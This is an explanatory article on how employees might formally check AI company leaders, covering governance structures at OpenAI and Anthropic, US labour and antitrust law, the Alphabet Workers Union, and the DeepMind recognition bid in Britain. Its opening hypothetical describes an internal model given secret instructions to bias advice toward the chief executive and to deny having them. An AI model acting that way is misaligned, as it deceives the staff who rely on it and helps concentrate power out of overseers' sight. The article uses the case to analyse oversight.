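# Unions, board seats and other formal staff checks on the leaders of AI companies

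## What formal staff voice is, and who decides inside an AI company today

Formal staff voice is employee influence based on law, contract or a company's constitution, so it does not depend on management's goodwill. Unions with bargaining contracts have it, as do company directors elected by the workforce. In most industries, it has dealt with pay, hours and layoffs. At companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), another issue is whether the people who build the models can check what their leaders do with them.

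Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells two engineers to add standing instructions to an internal model, which only the company's staff use. The model must bias its advice on hiring, research priorities and security towards what the chief executive wants, and deny having these instructions if anyone asks. Only the chief executive, a deputy and the two engineers know about the instructions, and several thousand colleagues keep using the model every day.

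The engineers given the order know about it and can refuse, but they have no power to stop it. In the United States, where employment is generally at will, the company can usually dismiss them for refusing and find somebody else. A colleague who notices something odd in the model's answers has no general right to see its instructions. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, entitles directors to inspect company records for purposes connected with their job, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. But a director who has never heard of the instructions has no reason to ask for them, so the board is unlikely to find out about the order.

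### What counts as formal

Staff who object to a decision of this kind can sign a petition, resign or leak. Any of these may work, but a leader may lawfully ignore a petition, and a resignation removes the objector from the company and ends that person's access to new information. A leak often breaches a confidentiality agreement and usually comes after the decision, because somebody has to be alarmed enough to risk a career over it. The force of these methods depends on circumstances, chiefly how hard the staff involved would be to replace. A formal right would still apply after a change of chief executive or in a worse job market.

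The forms on offer differ a good deal:

- A union bargains with the employer for a defined group of staff and, where the law allows, can call a strike.
- A staff seat on the board puts an employee director, whom the workforce elects or nominates, among the people who oversee the chief executive.
- A works council is a body that all employees of a workplace elect, separate from the union, with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent.
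- Employee ownership gives staff shares in the company, and sometimes the votes that go with them.
- A professional body, like the organised medical staff of a hospital, sets standards for its members and claims authority over some decisions on grounds of expertise.
- A safety council is a committee inside the company that reviews risky decisions and, in stronger versions, can hold them up.
- An ombudsperson is a neutral office that hears staff concerns in confidence and outside the chain of command.

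Safety councils and ombudspersons give staff formal voice when their powers are set out in a document that management cannot change alone, such as a collective agreement or the company's certificate of incorporation. If the chief executive can rewrite the council's charter or close the ombudsperson's office, staff have a useful channel for complaints but not formal voice. Much of the disagreement about company-run safety offices is over who can amend the documents that establish them.

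### The decisions at issue

Proposals for formal staff voice concern leadership decisions about a powerful model that could cause grave harm or concentrate power, not routine matters such as office leases.

A hidden instruction to a model, as in the hypothetical case, takes very few people and leaves little for others to see. Secret internal use takes more people. If leaders use an unreleased model to find weaknesses in other organisations' software, for example, or to plan a political campaign, the people who run the machines may notice the computing load without knowing its purpose. A release is much more visible, because large teams prepare it and know the date. Staff who object to a release usually argue about whether the model is safe enough. A military contract involves lawyers, sales staff and the engineers who install the system, though secrecy rules may forbid them to tell anyone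 else.

These differences affect which rights would be useful. A right to delay a release pending review could work well for releases but do nothing about an instruction that no reviewer knows about.

### Who has the last word

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls, OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI completed this arrangement in October 2025. That month the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake in the business at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*.

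Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints and removes every director of the OpenAI business, under terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. On safety and security, those directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", and a Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation can halt a release. This is a strong outside check on paper, but the two boards overlap. The Foundation announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY were joining both at once. A Foundation director who wanted to discipline the board of the business might therefore also be a member of it.

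OpenAI's employees choose none of these people. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, so staff cannot elect one, and OpenAI's *Our structure* mentions no staff seat at the Foundation either. In 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. He brings expertise, but he is the Foundation's appointee and is not accountable to current staff. The terms may also change. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock-market listing.

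Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between an outside trust and its founders. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a news article on the final prospectus.

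The outside body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set it up in 2023 and says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, and four were filled in late October, none of them by someone from Anthropic's staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

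The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company that seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including elections for the board seats that the trust does not fill. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. Each member of the founders' company has one vote, so any four of the seven can direct the share (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority forms, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The arrangement ends some time after fewer than three founders remain. Lichtenberg says the trigger is 90 days below that number, and Libnanews adds a further 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back.

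If the order in the hypothetical case came from Anthropic's chief executive, the trustees could not overrule it. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would have to persuade the directors they appointed to use their majority to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would. The board's safety and risk committee might take the matter up sooner. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trustees and directors have real power and do not answer to the chief executive, but that power works slowly, and they cannot use it until one of them hears about the order from somebody who has seen it.

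Anthropic's staff have no board seat. The trust and the founders' company can together elect every director, as Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Anthropic has created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no economic value but carries a vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

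If that reading is right, the staff vote gives employees no way to act against the founders and lets them side with the founders against the trust, the outside body that is supposed to watch them. But the founders could not overrule the trust without the staff, so employees would hold a veto over that one move. The vote would do nothing about a hidden instruction. Still, employees hold this vote as staff, under the company's constitution, and nothing comparable is on public record at the other four companies.

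Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet has final authority over it. Alphabet's shareholders elect its board, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes together because their shares carry ten votes each. No board seat is reserved for employees of DeepMind or the rest of Google.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 60% of the votes, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Directors who objected to one of his orders would therefore depend on him for their seats. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX's founder and chief executive, Elon Musk, has what Reuters calls "significant voting power" through a similar class of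 shares. As far as public accounts show, neither company reserves a board seat for its staff.

Founder control of this sort is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Employees who own ordinary shares can vote them, but they can't outvote a founder who holds most of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than the other AI companies in limiting their founders' control, but both rely on outsiders whom the staff did not choose and who depend on others to learn what happens inside the company.

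### Five conditions

Staff could do better as a check on leaders only if they know of the decision in time, are allowed to speak, have independent representatives, are willing to act, and can delay or stop the decision. If any one of these conditions is missing, the check fails, as the hypothetical case shows.

Even if a company's staff have an elected director, a strong union and a veto over new uses of internal models, nobody will invoke the veto if only four people know about the instructions. One of the engineers might tell the employee director, but directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality. If that duty bars the director from telling colleagues or a regulator, the director can only raise the matter in the boardroom and may lose the vote there. Even without the duty, the director may stay quiet after years of relying on management for promotion and standing. This is usually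 called capture, which happens when people meant to watch management come to depend on it or serve it.

Even an honest director who is free to speak needs listeners who care. The staff may admire the chief executive, hold stock that would lose half its value in a scandal, or think the instructions were justified. Even if all of them are outraged, the chief executive can consult them and carry on if their contract gives them only a right to be consulted.

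If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, and the conditions are surely not independent. For instance, a captured representative will also tell the staff less. But even an unreliable check can have some effect, because a chief executive who sees a one-in-three chance of exposure and defeat may decide not to give the order.

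People disagree about which form of staff power, if any, could meet all five conditions, and some think staff should have no such power even if one form did. Their views come first, starting with unions, followed by the evidence on each condition.

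## Organising without recognition: the Alphabet Workers Union and US labour law

The case for unions at AI companies starts from the scarcity of people who know how to train a frontier model. Some of them received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely calls such researchers irreplaceable for now and argues that, in the absence of legislation, their labour is one of the main influences on what the industry does.

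Executives seem to respond to them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks companies give way partly because many people inside want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing staff who decide they work for "the bad guys". International Business Times gives the example of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who dropped plans to spend a further $25 million on politics.

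A researcher who objects alone does not know how many colleagues agree, and the company can give the work to someone else. An organisation would let staff find out beforehand who would join them, and then refuse the work together. Its supporters think staff could then use the power that their scarcity gives them.

### Alexander's proposal

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a detailed version of this case in November 2026, for employees torn between resigning and staying. Most union campaigns seek recognition, meaning that the employer accepts, voluntarily or under legal compulsion, that the union bargains for a defined group of staff (the bargaining unit). Alexander expects AI researchers to do without it. They could instead rely on federal law, which protects concerted activity (action by two or more employees over working conditions) even where the employer recognises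 no union. He suggests that two OpenAI employees could put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", or call themselves a research council if "union" seemed too adversarial.

Once the group existed, the company could not lawfully fire people for belonging to it, talking to other members, planning demands or striking over working conditions. Alexander believes many safety demands would count as demands about working conditions, such as better staffing for safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. The issue he favours most is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, because it threatens the researchers' own jobs and so might attract colleagues who do not otherwise worry about safety.

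Employees could strike even over a demand unrelated to work, and would lose only their protection against being fired. Alexander thinks this matters little, because a company that fired dozens of nearly irreplaceable researchers at once would damage itself and make national news.

Alexander suggests several uses for such a group. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of leaking information about its experiments. Alexander says the accusations now appear to be false, and that a union might have made the company more careful. He suggests staff could also press companies to set a date for the independent evaluators they promised in September, or to publish how they divide their computing power. He thinks the group could also help well-meaning executives, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise if somebody inside the company could make trouble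 when it was broken.

Alexander says that a union that wins a majority vote can force the company to bargain, but he believes it faces tighter limits on campaigning about matters outside work. He adds that companies can replace strikers. He also concedes that the destruction of the world would probably not count as a working condition, because the legal test is whether the job is harmed beyond the harm to everything else.

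If Alexander is right that researchers' leverage comes mostly from the job market, much of what he proposes does not give staff a formal say, and people disagree about how long that leverage will last. Only the legal protection would give staff a formal say, so its limits matter more than he acknowledges.

The organisation closest to his proposal is the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. A New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times describes it as a side project that grew into an effort to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. According to Alexander, the coalition supports interested employees and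 is looking into other ways to organise, but neither account describes it as bargaining with an employer.

### What the law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and act together for "mutual aid and protection", as quoted in the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces the Act. According to the NLRB's *What is the National Labor Relations Act*, the Act protects even two employees acting together without a union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court held that the Act protected a walkout by seven machinists without a union, whom the company had fired after they left a bitterly cold workshop.

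The two engineers in the hypothetical case would meet the minimum number, but the subject of their protest would be more of a problem. They could plausibly argue that the model's biased hiring advice affects working conditions, but their main objection is to a secret concentration of power. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978) the Supreme Court accepted that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, including legislation, if these bear on their interests as employees. It added that the connection can become too remote for the Act to apply.

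Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. Employees who stay at work and draw their pay while refusing part of the job generally have none. A federal appeals court ruled this way in NLRB v. Montgomery Ward (1946), where staff would not process orders from another plant whose workers were on strike. The Act also does not protect a series of short strikes for the same goal, as JD Supra's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal* explains. A researcher worried about one project will usually want to refuse that project and carry on with the rest. To be on safer legal ground, the researcher would have to stop work altogether, with colleagues, over a working condition.

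Even a lawful strike carries some risk. All employees, "union or not", have the right to take part in a protected strike, according to the NLRB's *Strikes, Pickets and Protest*. If they strike over pay or conditions, the company may hire permanent replacements. The replaced strikers remain employees and go on a preferential hiring list for later vacancies, according to the NLRB's *Right to strike and picket*. This is a little better than Alexander's description, in which the company replaces strikers and then fires them because their jobs are taken. If they strike, even partly, over the employer's breach of labour law, the company must take them back at once. The company can lawfully fire people who join an unprotected strike, with no duty to rehire them.

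In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices. Alexander predicts that the threat of bad publicity would deter companies from mass dismissals. It did not deter Google, but the episode is only a partial test of his prediction because most of those fired were not elite AI researchers.

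The Act also leaves out some of the people with the most bargaining power. It covers employees but not supervisors, and a job title does not determine who is a supervisor, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act* notes. The statutory definition, which DocsTeach's *Transcript of National Labor Relations Act, as Amended Since 1935* reproduces, depends on authority over other workers, such as the power to hire, promote or discharge them. The power to assign or responsibly direct their work can also be enough if the person uses independent judgement.

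An ordinary research scientist would normally count as an employee, but a research lead who assigns work and is accountable for the results might not. The Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out company policy, in NLRB v. Bell Aerospace (1974). Its 1980 Yeshiva ruling applied that exclusion to university professors. A company can usually fire a supervisor or manager for joining a strike that would be lawful for the rest of the team. If a dozen leading researchers threatened to walk out, as in Alexander's example, several of them could well count as supervisors or managers.

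### What an employer must bargain over

An employer has no duty to bargain with a group that lacks majority support. Two employees can present a demand together, and the company may ignore it as long as it does not punish them for asking. Once a union has majority support in its bargaining unit, the company must negotiate with it in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", though the company does not have to agree to anything.

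Most high-stakes decisions fall outside that phrase. The leading case is First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981). The company cleaned nursing homes. It ended its contract with one of them after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. Their new union wanted to negotiate over the decision. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the decision's effects, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The Court said that when a decision about the direction of the business eliminates jobs, an employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labour relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business.

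The Court treated decisions on advertising, finance and "product type and design" as even less open to bargaining, because they affect employment only indirectly. Releasing a model is a decision about a product, and taking a military contract is a decision about whom to sell to. A union at an AI company could demand to negotiate over layoffs that followed either decision, but it would struggle to establish a right to negotiate over the decision itself.

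Recursive self-improvement is a better candidate, as Alexander suspects, because it would replace the people in the bargaining unit. But a company could meet a demand about jobs by guaranteeing researchers' salaries for five years and then automate their work as quickly as before, which would benefit the union's members without improving safety.

An employer may choose to bargain over other subjects. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), organisers at Google DeepMind in London want their agreement to include a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. An American company could sign a clause like that, and a court could enforce it as a contract. But under NLRB v. Borg-Warner (1958), neither side may hold up an agreement by insisting on a subject outside the legal duty to bargain, and a recognised union that struck to force such a clause could break the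 law. This supports Alexander's point that recognition brings restrictions along with rights.

### The Alphabet Workers Union since 2021

Staff at Google have tried a version of his proposal for nearly six years. The Alphabet Workers Union went public on 4 January 2021 with just over 200 members and the backing of the Communications Workers of America, a large national union. Eidelson (2021), in *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management*, reports that the new union was open to all of Alphabet's employees and contractors, and planned to collect dues, pay organising staff and elect its own board. Dues were 1% of a member's pay. The union meant to address the kinds of work Google takes on, as well as pay and job classification.

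The founders did not say whether they would seek a majority or formal recognition. Alphabet has never recognised the union as the representative of its direct employees. Kara Silverstein, Google's director of people operations, said at the launch that the company would "continue engaging directly with all our employees". By 2023 the union put its membership at about 1,400. Many members were contractors, but even if all had been direct employees, they would have made up less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce. That was too few to win an election across the company, although the union won elections in small groups of contractors.

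The union's clearest results concern pay and jobs. Weeks after the launch, a contractor at Google's data centre in South Carolina suspended Shannon Wait, a technician who had posted online about pay and her support for the union. The union filed a complaint with the NLRB. Wait got her job back, and Google agreed to a notice telling workers at the site that they could discuss their pay and conditions. This was the sort of protection Alexander has in mind, and it did not depend on recognition.

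Contractors have also sought formal recognition through the union, with mixed results. A YouTube Music team employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant voted unanimously to join in April 2023. The NLRB found that Google was a joint employer, meaning that it shared enough control over the team's work to be required to bargain too. Google contested this, and the team's members lost their jobs when Cognizant's contract with Google ended in early 2024, before they had negotiated with Google.

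Staff at the consulting firm Accenture who write for Google have got further. On 8 April 2026 the NLRB found that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain alongside Accenture, as the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) announced in a press release the next day. The union accuses Google of reorganising its operations since the original joint-employer ruling to escape that status. This account is the union's, and the union urges Google not to take the case to a federal court, which could still overturn the finding. If the finding stands, Google will have to negotiate with these workers over benefits and working conditions, but they would gain no say over which AI systems Google builds or sells.

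The union's largest recent campaign among direct employees is about layoffs. On 16 July 2026 members brought a petition with 4,500 signatures to Google's headquarters in California. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, did not meet them, but union leaders described a productive conversation with one of his staff, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). The campaign goes back to January 2023, when Google laid off 12,000 people. The signatories want guaranteed severance, a permanent policy of voluntary exit packages, an end to Google's performance review system, and the option to take severance as paid leave, which would help people whose visas or health cover depend on their job.

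About three times as many people signed the petition as belonged to the union in 2023, but they were still only around 2.4% of a workforce of more than 190,000. The petition makes no demands about military work or the release of models. Job security has an obvious appeal after several years of layoffs. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the industry's image of high salaries and creative freedom with the mass layoffs and surveillance that its workers now face. The law also gives employees firm protection when they campaign about job security.

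The union has achieved much less on how Google's technology is used. Staff protests made Google let a Pentagon AI contract lapse in 2018, but that was more than two years before the union existed. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use", as Lovely reports. There is no public sign that the union has ended or blocked a contract of this kind.

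This failure should be interpreted cautiously, since a union with under 1% of the workforce might do no better on severance, and the protesters in 2018 had the advantage of surprise. Members also care about what Google sells. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, began organising because of Israel's use of the company's technology in Gaza, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). He joined the Tech Workers Coalition, a separate group whose aims include a say in how technology affects the public. But American labour law often gives such people the least help on the campaigns that bring them into labour organising.

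Some disputes concern both working conditions and how a company develops AI. In May 2026 Meta employees started a petition against a programme that collects data on how they use their computers in order to train AI models. More than 1,600 people had signed by mid-June, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). The programme is plainly a working condition because it records the employees themselves. They would have had a much weaker legal claim if Meta had been training the same model on strangers' data.

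### A pact between staff at rival companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic fear antitrust trouble if they agree to this between themselves, according to two people cited by The Irish Times. The most ambitious part of Alexander's proposal is that the companies' employees could make the agreement instead.

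Alexander imagines that OpenAI's leaders want to build a looped transformer, a model that runs repeatedly through the same internal layers and, he says, would be harder to monitor. When staff object, Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI does not. OpenAI's union then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if their company built one. If they say yes, Altman no longer has that reason to go ahead. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, but thinks that a pact between two unions might give governments a starting point.

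US antitrust law gives unions more freedom to coordinate than companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts at first used it against unions. Congress then exempted ordinary union activity in the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. In United States v. Hutcheson (1941), the Supreme Court read these laws to mean that a union is exempt when it acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups". Two unions that each put pressure on their own employer over working conditions would have a good claim to that exemption.

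A union can lose its exemption from antitrust law when it acts with employers. In Allen Bradley v. Local 3 (1945), an electricians' union in New York had made agreements with local manufacturers and contractors. The contractors bought equipment only from manufacturers that dealt with the union, and those manufacturers sold only to contractors that also dealt with it. Outside firms lost the New York market and prices rose. The Supreme Court said the union could have pursued its ends alone, but was not exempt when it helped businesses control a market.

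United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965) is closer to Alexander's example. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union had agreed with large operators to impose the same wages on every mine, knowing that small operators could not afford them. The Court held that a union may decide for itself to seek equal terms from all employers, but it loses its antitrust exemption if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those terms on their competitors.

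If Altman agreed to drop the looped transformer on condition that OpenAI's union got Anthropic's staff to block it at Anthropic, the arrangement would look much like the one alleged in Pennington. It would be worse still if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quietly approved. Alexander acknowledges that his example may be borderline, depending on how closely it resembles "a nod-and-wink deal between Sam and Dario".

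Lack of recognition adds a further antitrust problem. In Connell Construction v. Plumbers Local 100 (1975), a union in Dallas had picketed a building contractor until it promised to give plumbing work only to firms with union contracts. The union did not represent the contractor's employees and did not want to. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the agreement from antitrust law, partly because it directly shut competitors out of the market and partly because it lay outside any bargaining relationship. An informal staff group that extracted a promise from an AI company about what to build could face the same objection. Alexander acknowledges in a footnote that recognised unions have broader antitrust exemptions.

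A safety motive would probably not make the pact lawful. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI researchers who said that a race between companies was unsafe would be making much the same argument. Theirs would concern the choice of research, not fees, however, and no court has ruled on anything quite like it.

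Alexander is not worried about borderline cases because he thinks litigation might last longer than the time left before human-level AI, and the penalties would probably be weak. He may be right about the delay, but antitrust law lets private parties sue for three times their losses, which could ruin a small organisation with no large union behind it.

The staff would also have to tell each other what they were refusing to build. An unreleased model design is likely to be a trade secret, and an OpenAI employee who described one to friends at Anthropic would give OpenAI grounds for dismissal that have nothing to do with labour law. Staff could avoid this by discussing only techniques that are already public, but that would leave out the secret projects that worry them most.

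In a more cautious version, each group would publish its own demand to its own employer and tie it to working conditions. The groups could choose the same demand, since Pennington allows a union to pursue a common policy on its own initiative. In Alexander's example, though, Altman needs to be confident that Anthropic will hold back. A public demand by Anthropic's staff might make Anthropic more likely to do so, but he could not ask their union for a guarantee without risking the exemption.

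## Seeking legal recognition: the Google DeepMind union bid in Britain

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to place the company under a legal duty to bargain with them, which the Alphabet Workers Union never achieved for Google's direct employees. They hope to be the first to unionise a frontier AI laboratory, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Under British law, a public body can force an unwilling employer to recognise a union. But the campaign is mostly about military contracts, and recognition does not require an employer to negotiate over its choice of customers.

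### From a members' vote to a legal application

Unite, a large general union, and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers, had already sought recognition across Google's UK business after the mass layoffs of 2023. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists layoffs, reorganisations, pay and grievance procedures among the reasons. Their joint application reached the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on recognition, in 2025. It had not led to recognition by May 2026, when Google told Fortune (2026) that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union.

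The DeepMind campaign began in February 2025, after Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. In spring 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98% of those who voted said yes. Press reports date the vote to April, while the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates it to May. Only union members could vote, and the announcement doesn't give the number of voters, so the 98% shows very little about opinion across the office.

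On 5 May the CWU and Unite wrote to Google asking for joint recognition and gave it ten working days to respond. Google refused in a letter of 19 May, made public the next day, but offered talks through the conciliation service Acas. That opened a 20-working-day negotiating period, which the two sides could extend by agreement, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

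The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and "acted in good faith from the outset". The unions applied to the CAC on 12 November.

By early December 2026 there was no public record of the CAC accepting the application or of anyone setting a ballot date. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would vote soon. She says the union would represent 1,200 employees, while Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles. The CAC has not published a figure.

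### How the law can force recognition

The CAC first checks that the employer has at least 21 workers and that the union holds a certificate showing it is independent of employers, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. At least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must also belong to the union. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers reduce this to as little as 2%, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

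Until 6 April 2026, a union also had to show, usually with a petition, that most workers in the bargaining unit would probably favour recognition. The government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that this test has ended, so it does not apply to the DeepMind application. Most applications pass the acceptance stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026).

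The next step is to settle who belongs in the bargaining unit. If the company and the unions cannot agree, the CAC decides, mainly by asking whether the unit is compatible with effective management. Google could argue for a larger unit, where a smaller share of staff might support the unions. British law, unlike American law, does not exclude supervisors, so research leads can belong to the unit and vote.

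If most people in the unit are already union members, the CAC can order recognition without a vote. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Annual Report 2024-2025* counts 15 such cases in the year, against 11 ballots. Otherwise the staff vote in secret. Before April 2026 a union needed a majority of the votes cast, and those yes votes also had to come from at least 40% of the whole unit. Now it needs only the majority. In a unit of 1,000 the change has these effects:

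| Votes cast | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed under the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 151 | 400 (impossible) |
| 500 | 251 | 400 |
| 700 | 351 | 400 |
| 900 | 451 | 451 |

The new rule therefore helps a union most when many people don't vote. Steinhorn reports that the DeepMind organisers hope for a turnout above 50%, although the law sets no minimum. If 601 people voted in a unit of 1,200, the union could win with 301 votes, about a quarter of the staff it would represent.

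A high turnout could hurt the union. In November 2026, staff at the British studios of the video game company Rockstar Games rejected recognition by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). With the same turnout in a unit of 1,000 at DeepMind, the union would need 467 votes to win. If it had only the 100 members required to apply, at least 367 of those votes would have to come from non-members. Rockstar's staff had different grievances, and the company had dismissed 31 union members a year earlier, so their vote is a weak guide to DeepMind's. But it shows that an active union in a technology company can have little support among other staff. A union that loses a ballot ordered by the CAC generally has to wait three years before it can apply again for the same unit.

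The 2025 Act also helps unions reach people who have not joined. Since October 2026, unions have been able to ask for access to a workplace, and the CAC can impose terms if the employer refuses. According to Covington, the model terms include weekly visits and meetings with staff. Unions can use this access to recruit and represent workers, but not to organise strikes.

Google quickly made an access agreement under these rules with Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other specialists. Prospect announced on 2 November that it could speak to Google staff across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*), including at King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect is not one of the unions in the DeepMind application, and the agreement gives it no bargaining rights. An employer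 can often block a recognition claim by first recognising another independent union for some of the same staff, but an access agreement does not have that effect.

If the CWU and Unite win, they and Google will have to agree on a method of bargaining, or the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) will impose one that a court can enforce. Recent cases give a rough idea of the timing. The CAC took about four weeks to decide whether to accept a July 2026 application concerning security and reception staff, according to its *Acceptance Decision* (2026). The CAC's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that a claim by railway workers took just over four months from application to recognition. At that pace the DeepMind case would end in late March 2027, though a dispute over the bargaining unit could delay it.

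### What staff want and what Google would have to discuss

According to Computer Weekly, the staff demand that Google stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

The law would not require Google to bargain over any of these. The statute, in *Schedule A1 Collective Bargaining* (2007), defines bargaining as negotiation over "pay, hours and holidays", unless the parties agree to add other matters. Employees told Steinhorn that management has relied on this limit to argue that a union could not legally negotiate over which contracts and technologies staff work on. Business strategy and corporate governance also fall outside the scope of bargaining, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls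 to unionise*.

The unions' request to Google asked only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so they evidently know the legal limit. But the organisers told colleagues in November that they also wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", and Bot Mutiny reports that they will demand an end to the military contracts if they win recognition. Google is right that the law would not compel it to discuss these demands, though it could choose to. The unions' plan makes sense if recognition gives them members, meetings with management and a stronger position to ask for more.

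The limit is also a little flexible. The Court of Appeal ruled for pilots who wanted the airline Jet2 to negotiate more fully over rosters, according to Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). DeepMind's unions might similarly argue that a promise not to cut the bonuses of people who refuse military work is about pay, though they would struggle to argue that the military contract itself is.

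Staff would not learn much about these contracts through recognition either. An employer must give a recognised union information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects the recognition covers. The employer can also withhold information on grounds of national security or confidentiality.

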